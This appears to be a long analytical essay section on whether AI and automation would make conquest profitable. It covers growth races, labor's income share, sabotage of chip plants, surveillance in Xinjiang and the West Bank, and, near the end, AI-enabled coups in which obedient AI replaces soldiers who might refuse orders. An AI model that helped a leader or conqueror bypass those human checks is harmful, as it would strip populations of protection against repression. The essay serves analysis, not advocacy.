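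Military productivity could also rise much faster than it used to. Many civilian inventions since 1950, such as better washing machines or supermarket checkouts, did little for armies, but AI is more general. Software that guides a robot around a warehouse could help guide a drone around a city, and a system that plans deliveries could plan military supplies. If every civilian improvement raised *m* in the same proportion as *c*, higher productivity would no longer make conquest more expensive.

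Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has long written about advanced AI, expects AI to have very large military effects. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he considers AI that can do whatever the most productive people can. Weapons that do not need human operators could be as small as insects, and a large automated industry could make trillions of them. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition killed hundreds of enemy soldiers for each one it lost, largely because its guided weapons hit their targets. A few decades' difference in technology produced that result. If AI sped up progress enough, a country one or two years behind might be similarly outmatched, and the leading country might even disarm it without significant casualties on either side.

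Two things could limit this. A factory robot's software does not provide explosives, armor or radios that work under jamming, so some military technology would still need its own investment. The defender also has AI, and if both sides' weapons improve together, the attacker's robots fight better but face stronger defenses, so *M* rises along with *m*. AI therefore makes conquest cheaper mostly for a power that is clearly ahead, which also has the most to gain from growing at home.

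### Outgrowing a rival

A power that is far enough ahead might become dominant without conquest. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Today, large and small economies can grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Growth may then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

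Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's initial output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and all the others have a combined output of 40. With *k* at 0.001 and time in years, the country first grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%. After ten years it produces 150 and they produce 67. After sixteen years it produces 1,500 and they produce 111, which gives it 93% of total output. Soon afterward the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow at some point.

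This works only if the leader starts with more than half of world output. Otherwise the other countries could trade with each other, form a larger economy and outgrow the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Davidson thinks it could pass one half if it leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

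A country that cut off trade would lose output, because no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it might have to rediscover what the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML knows before it could make more chips. Davidson answers that the loss might be brief, because a country whose output doubles every year or faster could soon recover from even a two-thirds drop.

Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously as an objection. Followers can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers of a foreign one. The leader's own companies would also help them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell advice to foreign manufacturers. German companies, for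 example, would then build the new robots in their own factories. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to block such sales. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to do this, by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that copying will become much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee will know the secrets and be able to leak them or sell them to a spy. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The argument is weaker for products that customers can take apart, because the leader could protect those only by giving up most of its exports.

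The commenter's exception matters to the choice between growth and conquest. Davidson deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A country can grow peacefully at home, but its rivals can see that they will soon be helpless and would do better to fight before then.

### When growth at home runs out

A state gains more from growth at home than from conquest as long as it has somewhere to put new robots to work. Shulman expects an automated economy to double within months, then stop growing when it runs short of natural resources. To judge how fast machines might reproduce, he looks at how quickly investments return what was put into them. The best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in less than a year. Duckweed, a plant, doubles in a couple of days, which shows that much faster copying is physically possible.

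Energy would probably limit growth on Earth. Shulman puts human energy use at around 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing a tenth of this sunlight would provide about 2,000 times as much energy as people use now. Using much more than that, from any source, would produce enough waste heat to warm the planet dangerously. A 2,000-fold increase is only about eleven doublings, which would take eleven years at one doubling a year and less than a year at one a month. An automated industry that began at a thousandth the size of today's economy would need ten more doublings.

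As the limit approaches, conquest becomes more attractive relative to growth. A robot with no power supply earns nothing, so sending it to war costs almost nothing. Interest rates would probably fall too, since nobody could double their money by building more machines. At a 1% interest rate, a territory that yields 10 a year is worth 1,000, compared with 10 when machines doubled every year and the rate was 100%. Land and sunlight would also be the scarcest resources, so the territory would probably yield more. Rich states would again get most of their income from territory, like the land-oriented states that Markowitz and colleagues found most willing to fight for it.

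So growth at home stops being the better investment when a robot can add more by taking a rival's resources than by using what is still free. This could happen well after the rival powers have filled their own territory. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and the oceans are largely international waters. The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy as Earth, enough for another thirty-one doublings. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty there, but it might not stop them from sending machines.

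The free resources could also go to whoever reaches them first. If industry doubled every month, a country with a one-year lead could have 4,096 times its original industry before the next country began. Shulman thinks its robots might by then occupy the Moon and the asteroids, and that the latecomers would be too weak to remove them. The latecomers could later copy all the leader's technology and still be permanently poorer. He adds that a leader might have fewer moral qualms about outgrowing its rivals than about attacking them.

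If one power gets that far ahead, it has little need for conquest, and the others are unlikely to succeed at it. Conquest for profit becomes a serious option mainly when several similarly strong powers reach the limits at about the same time, so that each can gain resources only from the others.

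## Automated production and the value of a conquered country

How much a conqueror could gain depends on what is worth taking in a country where machines do the work. People who expect automation to make conquest more profitable point out that most of a rich economy's value now comes from its people. People are hard to control, and killing or expelling them destroys most of that value, so a strong state usually does better to trade with a weak one. The United States could defeat Mexico, for example, but Mexico's land, mines and machines would not be worth the trouble of an occupation, and the United States would lose a valuable trading partner.

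If machines can do the same work as people, nobody will pay a person more for it than a machine costs to run. People then get most of their income from what they own, which is easier for a conqueror to take than their labor. An army can hold a mine without the miners' consent, bring in its own machines, keep whatever they produce beyond their cost, and go on trading with the territory much as before. Economics supports some steps of this argument better than others.

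### People's share of income

Workers earn most of the income in rich countries, although their share has been falling. In the United States it went from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Most of the rest goes to the owners of buildings, equipment and companies. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, much less than in the distant past.

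Conquerors can take part of what people earn, but they have always needed those people to keep working. Germany took more than a fifth of French output each year during the occupation, and it could do so only with the help of French workers, officials and police.

### When machines can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages once AI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through robots. He measures work by the computing power that would replace it. A person whose job would take 100 units of computing power frees those units for other uses, so an employer will pay at most what they are worth before switching to the machine.

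This puts a ceiling on labor's share of income. If *H* is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and *Q* is the computing power the economy has, labor's share cannot exceed *H*/(*Q* + *H*). The ceiling is 50% when *Q* equals *H* and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Population grows slowly and Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, so labor's share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

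An economy in which people's work hardly counts could come many years after AI that can do every job. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. Computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold from that level to reach even the low end. Labor's share could fall well before then, though, since the formula gives only an upper limit on it and software may do many jobs with far less computing than a brain uses.

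In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, as long as land and other natural resources are not scarce. But their income becomes a tiny share of a much larger economy.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so trading with them will always be worthwhile. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, accepts this but points out that the gains may be very small. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at some tasks, but engines wiped out most of their economic value. Losing a whole population as trading partners would leave a conqueror worse off, but perhaps not by enough to deter it.

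Korinek places this change in a longer history. In farming societies, output depended on land and labor. Land was scarce, and the population grew until an additional worker produced barely enough to survive. After industrialization, output depended on capital and labor. People could build machines faster than the population grew, so labor became scarce and wages rose about twentyfold. Once machines can replace workers completely, labor is no scarcer than machines. This account fits the history of conquest fairly well. Rulers fought over territory when land was scarce, and large conquests became rarer as labor became the more valuable input.

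A more serious objection is that people may want some things only from other people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for these things could keep labor's share high. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of services that only people can provide, such as live music. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. But when *K* is already 10, one more unit of machine-made goods adds almost no satisfaction. If *L* is 1 and prices are proportional to the value of one more unit of each, the consumer would spend about 99% of the budget on human services.

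Trammell doubts that this will happen. Natural beaches and minerals are also in limited supply and could absorb the spending instead. Listening to a human band also takes an hour that a person could spend on something machines do far better. And some machine-made goods never lose their appeal because people want more of them than their rivals have. His first example is military equipment, since each side will go on paying for more if the larger force nearly always wins.

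The amount a conqueror can collect matters more to it than labor's share of the country's income. If a country's minerals yield 40 a year, they are equally worth taking whether its musicians earn 10 or 1,000. The musicians would probably stop earning that income under occupation, but the loss would matter to the conqueror only if it had been counting on their taxes.

### Where the income goes instead

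Any income that labor loses goes to the owners of other inputs, mostly machines. Machines are a poor reason for conquest because a state can build its own. One of Nvidia's leading AI chips cost around $60,000 in 2024, and Korinek is certain that the same computing power will be much cheaper within a few years. Seizing a robot saves the cost of building another, and Trammell notes that most equipment wears out within a decade or two. A conqueror therefore gains from captured machines once, while land and minerals can produce income every year.

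So the argument depends on how much land, minerals and sites for generating energy will earn in an automated economy. Their 5% share shows few signs of rising. Trammell expects it to approach 100% eventually, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but thinks it may stay low for a long time before that. Korinek thinks energy, housing and food may become more expensive relative to robots and wages. He adds that when land was expensive in the past, people found ways to use less of it, such as building skyscrapers. Song (2026) uses a more formal model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* and finds that automation raises the income of scarce resources only if people spend less in total on the goods it makes cheap.

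Korinek explains in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* that the most valuable input will be whichever one holds back growth, and he does not think anybody knows which one that will be. It could be energy or certain rare metals. A state that conquered its neighbor for lithium might find ten years later that copper was more valuable.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht questions whether labor's share would vanish. That would require investment to keep earning a good return however much capital accumulates, and he thinks it won't if production also needs something like land. But if a shortage of land limits automated production, land becomes more valuable, so his objection also strengthens the case that territory will be worth fighting for.

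### What survives a conquest

Assets differ in how well they come through a war and in whether a conqueror could have obtained the same thing at home.

| Asset | Likely state after a conquest | Could the conqueror produce it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and minerals | Mostly intact | No |
| Power plants | Easy to damage, but the site remains | Yes, if it has the fuel, sun or rivers |
| Factories and robots | Damaged, or locked by their owners | Yes |
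| Data centers | As for factories, and soon out of date | Yes, if it can get the chips |
| AI model weights | Deleted, or copied abroad | Yes, by training its own models |
| Skills and institutions | Partly lost as people leave or refuse to help | Slowly |

Much of what people own would be useless to a conqueror. Trammell points out that a cheap house does not help make robots, chips or energy. Most of its price comes from the building or, in a city, from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which would be more useful to a conqueror who wanted land for solar panels.

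Once factories need no skilled local workers, they can be built almost anywhere, including places where nobody lives. This weakens the case for seizing a particular industrial region. Owners can also move their wealth out of a threatened country more easily. Trammell makes this point about taxes, but it applies equally to invasion. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the safer one. The safer country will hold twice as much as the other after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%. A country that expects an attack might therefore contain much less capital by the time the attacker is ready.

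Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and they determine what it can do. They are stored as a file, so their owner can delete them in minutes or keep a copy with an ally. A conqueror that captured them could use them immediately. But a hacker could steal the same file without a war, and capturing one copy would not deprive the defender's allies of theirs.

Skills are a weaker defense against conquest than they used to be. Korinek expects machines to learn written knowledge quickly, but to need practice to gain the implicit knowledge that many jobs require, such as how to restore an antique clock. An aging power grid presumably has many quirks that only its engineers know. Korinek thinks machines will pick up this knowledge faster than a new human employee would, so engineers who refused to help might delay the conqueror for months, but not permanently. Patents and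 copyrights are harder to exploit, because they earn money only while the law stops others from copying. A conqueror could collect royalties abroad only if foreign courts kept enforcing its claims.

### Wrecking the prize

Defenders can also destroy their own assets to make conquest less attractive. The main modern debate about this is over Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces around 90% of the world's most advanced chips on an island that China has vowed to bring under its control. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades, which would make the island "positively costly to maintain". Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later compared the idea to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered in 1940.

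Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded that the military would defend the country's industrial facilities against anybody who tried to bomb them, TechSpot reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* says that such plans give China useful propaganda and could make the Taiwanese less willing to resist. It also says they are unlikely to deter anybody. China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before it made chips, and would want it as much if it were a poor farming country.

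TSMC's plants might stop producing after a Chinese conquest even if no one bombed them, because they need a steady supply of foreign equipment, parts and technical support. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the few that make machines no one else can replace. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told lawmakers that if China seized TSMC, production would stop without ASML's lithography equipment, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that control over such machines could deter a war over Taiwan where aircraft carriers would not.

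War might wreck the plants even if nobody intended it. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told an American television interviewer that war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), on the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞. The article also describes a proposal from a Beijing social media account that writes about Taiwan. The account suggests that after unification China should guarantee TSMC's control over its own management, give it access to the mainland market, and ensure that ordinary Taiwanese share in the profits. These offers are meant for a company and a public whose cooperation the new rulers expect to need.

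The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes how China might try to avoid the damage. In its 2027 scenario, Chinese forces begin live-fire exercises around Taiwan while Xi Jinping calls the chip companies' main suppliers and customers. He assures them that their shipments are safe, as are shipments of coal and gas for the power stations that serve the plants. China would be coercing Taiwan without invading it, and the plan would work only if foreign suppliers accepted his assurance.

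More automation could make sabotage easier. The owner of a factory full of robots may be able to disable them all with a single command, whereas no government could have disabled the French workforce that way in 1940. Destroying robots also harms the defending population less than burning its fields. But a conqueror with plenty of its own machines can replace wrecked ones. It cannot replace land or minerals, but the defender can do little lasting damage to those. Sabotage therefore hurts the conqueror most when the asset is both fragile and hard to rebuild, like a chip plant today, and gives little protection to a country invaded for its minerals.

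### The ledger with machines

The invented accounts given at the start can now include automated production. Machines return output to its prewar level of 100 because they do not strike or work slowly. They cost 60 a year, which covers power, parts, repairs and what the same machines would have earned at home. Everything else in the accounts stays the same.

| Line | Local workers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
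| Output under occupation | 70 a year | 100 a year |
| Keeping the workers or machines | −45 a year | −60 a year |
| Holding cost | −15 a year | −15 a year |
| **Surplus** | **10 a year** | **25 a year** |
| Value today, at 5% | 200 | 500 |
| Cost of the war | −150 | −150 |
| Penalties from outsiders | −80 | −80 |
| **Net result of conquest** | **−30** | **270** |

A loss of 30 becomes a gain of 270, although machines cost more to run than workers cost to keep. The improvement comes entirely from higher output. The table also includes no cost to the conqueror for supporting people who no longer have work.

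The machine cost of 60 is questionable. If machines cost 60 and output is 100, the other 40 must come from something the machines could not have had at home, such as better land or richer ores. That is eight times the 5% share that natural resources earn in the world economy today. If the territory's resources also earned 5%, the machines, including their owners' returns, would cost 95, and the conqueror would lose 10 a year after paying the holding cost. To break even on the whole war, the territory's natural resources would have to provide about 26.5% of its output.

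Full automation is therefore not enough to make an average country worth conquering. Countries with unusually rich resources could become worth conquering much earlier, but automation would change the least in the most obvious cases, such as oil-producing countries. Oil fields already need few workers, yet powerful states leave them alone. Automation would make the most difference where valuable resources now take a great deal of labor to exploit.

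Capturing machines intact would add a one-time gain. If they would cost 100 to replace, the conqueror's net gain would rise from 270 to 370. Sabotage could eliminate that extra 100. If it also stopped all production for two years while the conqueror kept paying to hold the territory, the net gain would fall by about another 74, to 196, so the conquest would still be profitable.

A higher interest rate would reduce the conqueror's gain more. Trammell expects rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. The conquest in the table stops being profitable at about 11%. At 20%, the surplus would be worth only 125, and the conqueror would lose 105.

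### How far automation has come

As of December 2026, no state could run a conquered country with machines, but AI's ability to do paid work has grown quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that figure understates what they can do now.

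But freelancers do these projects on a computer, and an occupier mostly needs physical work. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive. Robots have made progress too. Carmakers are trying out humanoid robots in factories, and researchers have tested whether general-purpose language models can control robots.

A robot that failed only once in 25 attempts would still need someone to deal with its failures on a working production line. Carmakers also want their robots to succeed, so such trials do not show how machines would cope in a factory whose former staff had hidden the manuals and cut the cables.

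But a conqueror does not have to wait until machines can do everything. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for economic growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Bottlenecks probably include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and moving goods, but not design, hospitality or literature. A conqueror that wanted only a territory's minerals and energy could let the restaurants there close, so it would need to automate far fewer kinds of work than a government that wanted its own citizens to live well.

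### While some workers are still essential

Automation may stay incomplete for a long time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which labor's share of income falls as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new kinds of human work appear, or about 60% if enough appear to offset the automation. At either level, a conqueror would still depend heavily on local people.

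Even one essential job can preserve some of this dependence. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy in which machines do all the cognitive work but people must still do some physical task. Output is proportional to *C*^(1−β) × *P*^β, where *C* is cognitive work, *P* is physical work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much physical work matters. However cheap computing becomes, workers still earn a share β of all income.

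The same formula can be used to estimate the damage from a strike. With β at 0.6, close to labor's share in the United States today, output falls to 66% of normal if half the workers stay home and to 25% if nine-tenths do. With β at 0.2, it falls only to 87% and 63%. Partial automation therefore makes a partial strike much less damaging. A complete strike still stops all production, so the occupier's problem becomes keeping a small number of people at work.

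A small workforce is easier to bribe, guard or replace than a large one. Replacing the 130,000 Indian employees of British India with Britons would have cost £39 million a year. If machines had done nine-tenths of that work, Britain could have filled the remaining 13,000 posts with Britons for £3.9 million a year, not much more than the £3.3 million it paid its Indian employees. It would also have had to buy the machines, but it could have chosen whether to depend on Indian clerks.

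Each remaining worker may have more power as long as nobody can replace them. In one of Korinek's simulations, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then collapse. Restrepo also finds that workers whose jobs resist automation can earn large premiums, which vanish when machines take over their last task. The premiums disappear gradually if automation is limited by computing power, but if it is limited by missing software, they disappear as soon as somebody writes it. A country that relied on its indispensable technicians to deter conquerors could therefore lose that protection almost overnight because of an invention made elsewhere.

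## Automated policing and the cost of holding territory

Automated production raised the surplus in the ledger, but the conqueror still paid 15 a year to hold the territory, and most of that money pays for people. In 2001, 300 American special forces with air support and Afghan allies brought down the Taliban government. By mid-2003, 15,000 American and allied soldiers were in Afghanistan to secure the country, according to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003). Even a much larger force later did not stop the Taliban from returning to power in 2021.

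### How many people it takes

Guerrillas can strike anywhere, so an army has to protect and watch people wherever they live. The RAND analyst Quinlivan (1995) argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the size of the force needed therefore depends on the population, and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas. He compared how many soldiers and police governments had used to keep order in different places.

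| Place | Soldiers and police | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | One for every 450 civilians | 2.2 |
| United States, ordinary policing | Police only | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 115,000 | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, until the mid-1990s | 32,000 | 20 |

The American zone of Germany had a low ratio of security forces to inhabitants because few Germans were still fighting. Ruthlessness did not let India manage with a small force against Sikh militants in Punjab. Its security forces were notorious for summary executions and for making people disappear, but the campaign still took more than twice the ratio in the American zone.

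In Malaya, where Britain was fighting communist guerrillas, about 71,000 of the 111,000 security personnel were police, mostly local men. A part-time Home Guard had another 210,000 members. Britain reached 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents only because so many people in Malaya were willing to serve.

Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", but a ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants became a rule of thumb. In 2003 he calculated that this ratio would require 500,000 foreign troops in Iraq, which had nearly 25 million people (quoted in OxBlog's *Three Not So Easy Pieces*, 2003). The United States had about 150,000 there.

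The rule has a weak basis. It came from 13 cases, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), and McGrath's *Troop Density* found some of the assumptions behind it questionable. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested such rules on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War and found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000. Studies do generally agree that more troops go with better results, according to a review in Small Wars Journal. A conqueror therefore cannot calculate in advance how many soldiers will be enough, but can expect to do worse with fewer.

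Soldiers also need rest and retraining. If they serve six-month tours with two years between them, an army needs five soldiers for each one it keeps abroad. A guard post staffed around the clock needs more than four people working 40-hour weeks. Machines need charging and repairs, but they don't sleep or take leave, so a robot that did only one guard's work at a time could still replace several people.

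American troops in Iraq cost about $4 billion a month in 2003, or $320,000 a year for each soldier, according to *Occupation*, an article on the website Antiwar.com. At that price, Quinlivan's 500,000 would have cost $160 billion a year, or $6,400 per Iraqi, several times what the average Iraqi produced. On top of the cost of the troops, President Bush asked Congress for $71 billion for security and rebuilding, according to The Atlantic Monthly's *Primary Sources* (2003). By 2014, the Congressional Research Service counted $815 billion in spending on the Iraq war.

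### Telling resisters from bystanders

A large force can still fail if it does not know whom to arrest. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguished selective violence, which harms only people who resist, from indiscriminate violence. Selective violence deters resistance because people who obey are safe, and indiscriminate violence removes that safety.

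An occupier that wants to use violence selectively needs the names of its opponents, and these usually come from neighbors. But people inform only where the occupier is strong enough to protect them from revenge, so the occupier learns least where resistance is strongest. Informers also lie, and Kalyvas found that many denunciations had more to do with private quarrels than with politics.

Collecting this information by hand takes a great many people. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That is more than 5 employees and 11 informers per 1,000 people. The Stasi also worked in its own language and had the ordinary police and the army to back it up.

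Earlier machines seem to have made territory harder to hold. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that highly mechanized armies were less likely to defeat them. They argue that this is because soldiers in vehicles have less contact with local people, and so learn less from them, than soldiers who live among them and buy food from them.

AI might reverse this effect because it can collect and sort information itself. However, face recognition only identifies people. Software that predicts which side they are on has to be extremely accurate, because resisters are rare. Suppose 25,000 people in a population of 25 million actively resist. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 22,500 correct names and about 250,000 wrong ones. An occupier that arrested everybody on the list would be back to indiscriminate punishment.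 For nine out of ten names to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

An occupier can narrow its list of suspects by combining sources such as phone locations, purchases and messages. It also has to learn from its mistakes, which is difficult if the people it arrests confess whether or not they are guilty.

### What machines can do

Surveillance is the most automated part of policing. People used to have to watch camera footage and listen to wiretaps. Software can now search video for a face or a license plate, and language models can read messages in most major languages. If everybody in a country of 25 million produced 10,000 words a day and software read them at 20 cents per million words, it would cost about $18 million a year, enough to keep 57 American soldiers in Iraq for a year. Intercepting the messages and transcribing speech would cost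 much more.

Identifying people in public has also become easier. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes how people sorted through photographs of jaywalkers so that Chinese cities could put their faces on billboards, though the cities appeared to be using facial recognition. Police smart glasses worked only if a person stood still for several seconds. The technology has improved a great deal since then. Even before it improved, the billboards may have worked, because people who believe that cameras recognize them will behave as if they do.

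Armies already use sensors and remote-controlled guns for guarding, which let one soldier watch over several positions. Drones do some patrolling. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, and the footage sometimes shows that no officer needs to go. Ground robots are at an earlier stage. In late 2024, police in Wenzhou, China, tested a ball-shaped robot that can fire nets, and in early 2025 a humanoid robot joined a patrol in Shenzhen, where it waved at passers-by. Human officers walked beside both robots.

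Automation has changed arrests the least. A robot that arrests somebody has to get through doors, hold a struggling person without injuring them and cope with angry relatives. Killing is technically much easier. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. An occupier that automates killing before arrest will be tempted to kill suspects it would once have questioned, losing whatever information they had.

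Governing is largely office work, which suits AI better. The British in India relied on local clerks who knew who held which field. In a 2022 trial covering nine French departments, the tax office used software to compare aerial photographs with property records and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. A conqueror could survey farmland and buildings the same way without asking any local official, and language models could translate the registers and answer routine letters. Somebody would still have to settle ownership disputes, and people may not accept a foreign machine's decision.

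### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of purchases by police and other public security agencies. The data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

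When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centered on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works. Places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause the unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They first estimated which weather conditions go with more unrest when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI.

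A one-standard-deviation increase in police purchases of facial-recognition AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other government agencies. This suggests that the result does not simply reflect rich or well-run prefectures buying more technology.

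Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people the following year, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. For a conqueror, this is at least as important as the effect on unrest, since it suggests that the software replaced some patrol officers. But a department that hires fewer people may still keep most of its existing staff.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data come from news reports, which the government censors, although the results were similar for types of unrest that censors probably treat differently. Most importantly, the protesters were citizens of an established state with a large police force and little armed opposition. The study shows that AI can make an effective police force more effective, but an occupier often has to build its police force from nothing.

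### Xinjiang and the West Bank

Xinjiang, in western China, is closer to an occupation, since many of its Uyghurs regard Chinese rule as foreign. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch examined its mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate people for things like using too much electricity. According to leaked government documents, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

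This technology did not replace people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in the year starting August 2016, nearly 4 for every 1,000 people. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay with local families and report on them. Spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan, or 5% of the region's output.

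China has reported no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2017. But the authorities also locked up hundreds of thousands of people, so nobody can tell how much software contributed to the lack of reported attacks. Xinjiang may also be a poor guide to the staffing later systems will need, because much of the staff's work there was collecting data and typing it in.

In the West Bank, Israeli soldiers use a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and look them up in a military database, Wolf Pack. The app shows a color indicating whether the soldier should let the person pass, question them or arrest them. In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, which scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron. The army has also installed a remote-controlled turret in Hebron that can fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets.

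These systems help a 19-year-old conscript who speaks little Arabic do work that once required local knowledge. Yet Israel still keeps hundreds of soldiers in the part of Hebron it controls, where roughly 34,000 people live. About 700 soldiers would meet Quinlivan's ratio of 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents.

Machines without people on board can still need large crews. In 2011 the US Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. AI can now do much of the analysts' work, but aircraft still need maintenance. So far, automation has let occupiers watch many more people with each officer. China in Xinjiang and Israel in the West Bank have used this mainly to tighten control, but a conqueror seeking profit might accept looser control and save money by employing fewer officers.

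### Soldiers who refuse orders

Soldiers and police can disobey orders. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) warns that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of the officers and soldiers who have sometimes held leaders back. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025) builds on this to explain how a few people could seize a state. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer have to persuade them to cooperate.

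In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many people were dissatisfied with its rule. Its soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and it could not run the country without other people's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could have replaced the people who stopped cooperating.

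Davidson and colleagues think lawmakers and the public will probably press for military AI that follows the law, so they do not assume it will obey every order. But a head of state could demand systems that put presidential orders first, and in a crisis the military might deploy them before anyone had settled how they should respond to illegal orders.

These arguments concern a government's power over its own people, and they apply somewhat differently abroad. Foreign soldiers are less likely to refuse orders, because they are not being told to shoot their neighbors. Local recruits are much less reliable. In April 2004 a battalion of the new Iraqi army, about 620 men, refused to join the American attack on Fallujah because they had not signed up to fight Iraqis. The Paris police rebelled against the Germans in 1944, and the Indian soldiers who mutinied in 1857 nearly ended British rule. A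 conqueror would therefore gain most by replacing its local police and soldiers with machines. Automation would also weaken nonviolent resistance, which works partly by winning over the people who are supposed to suppress it.

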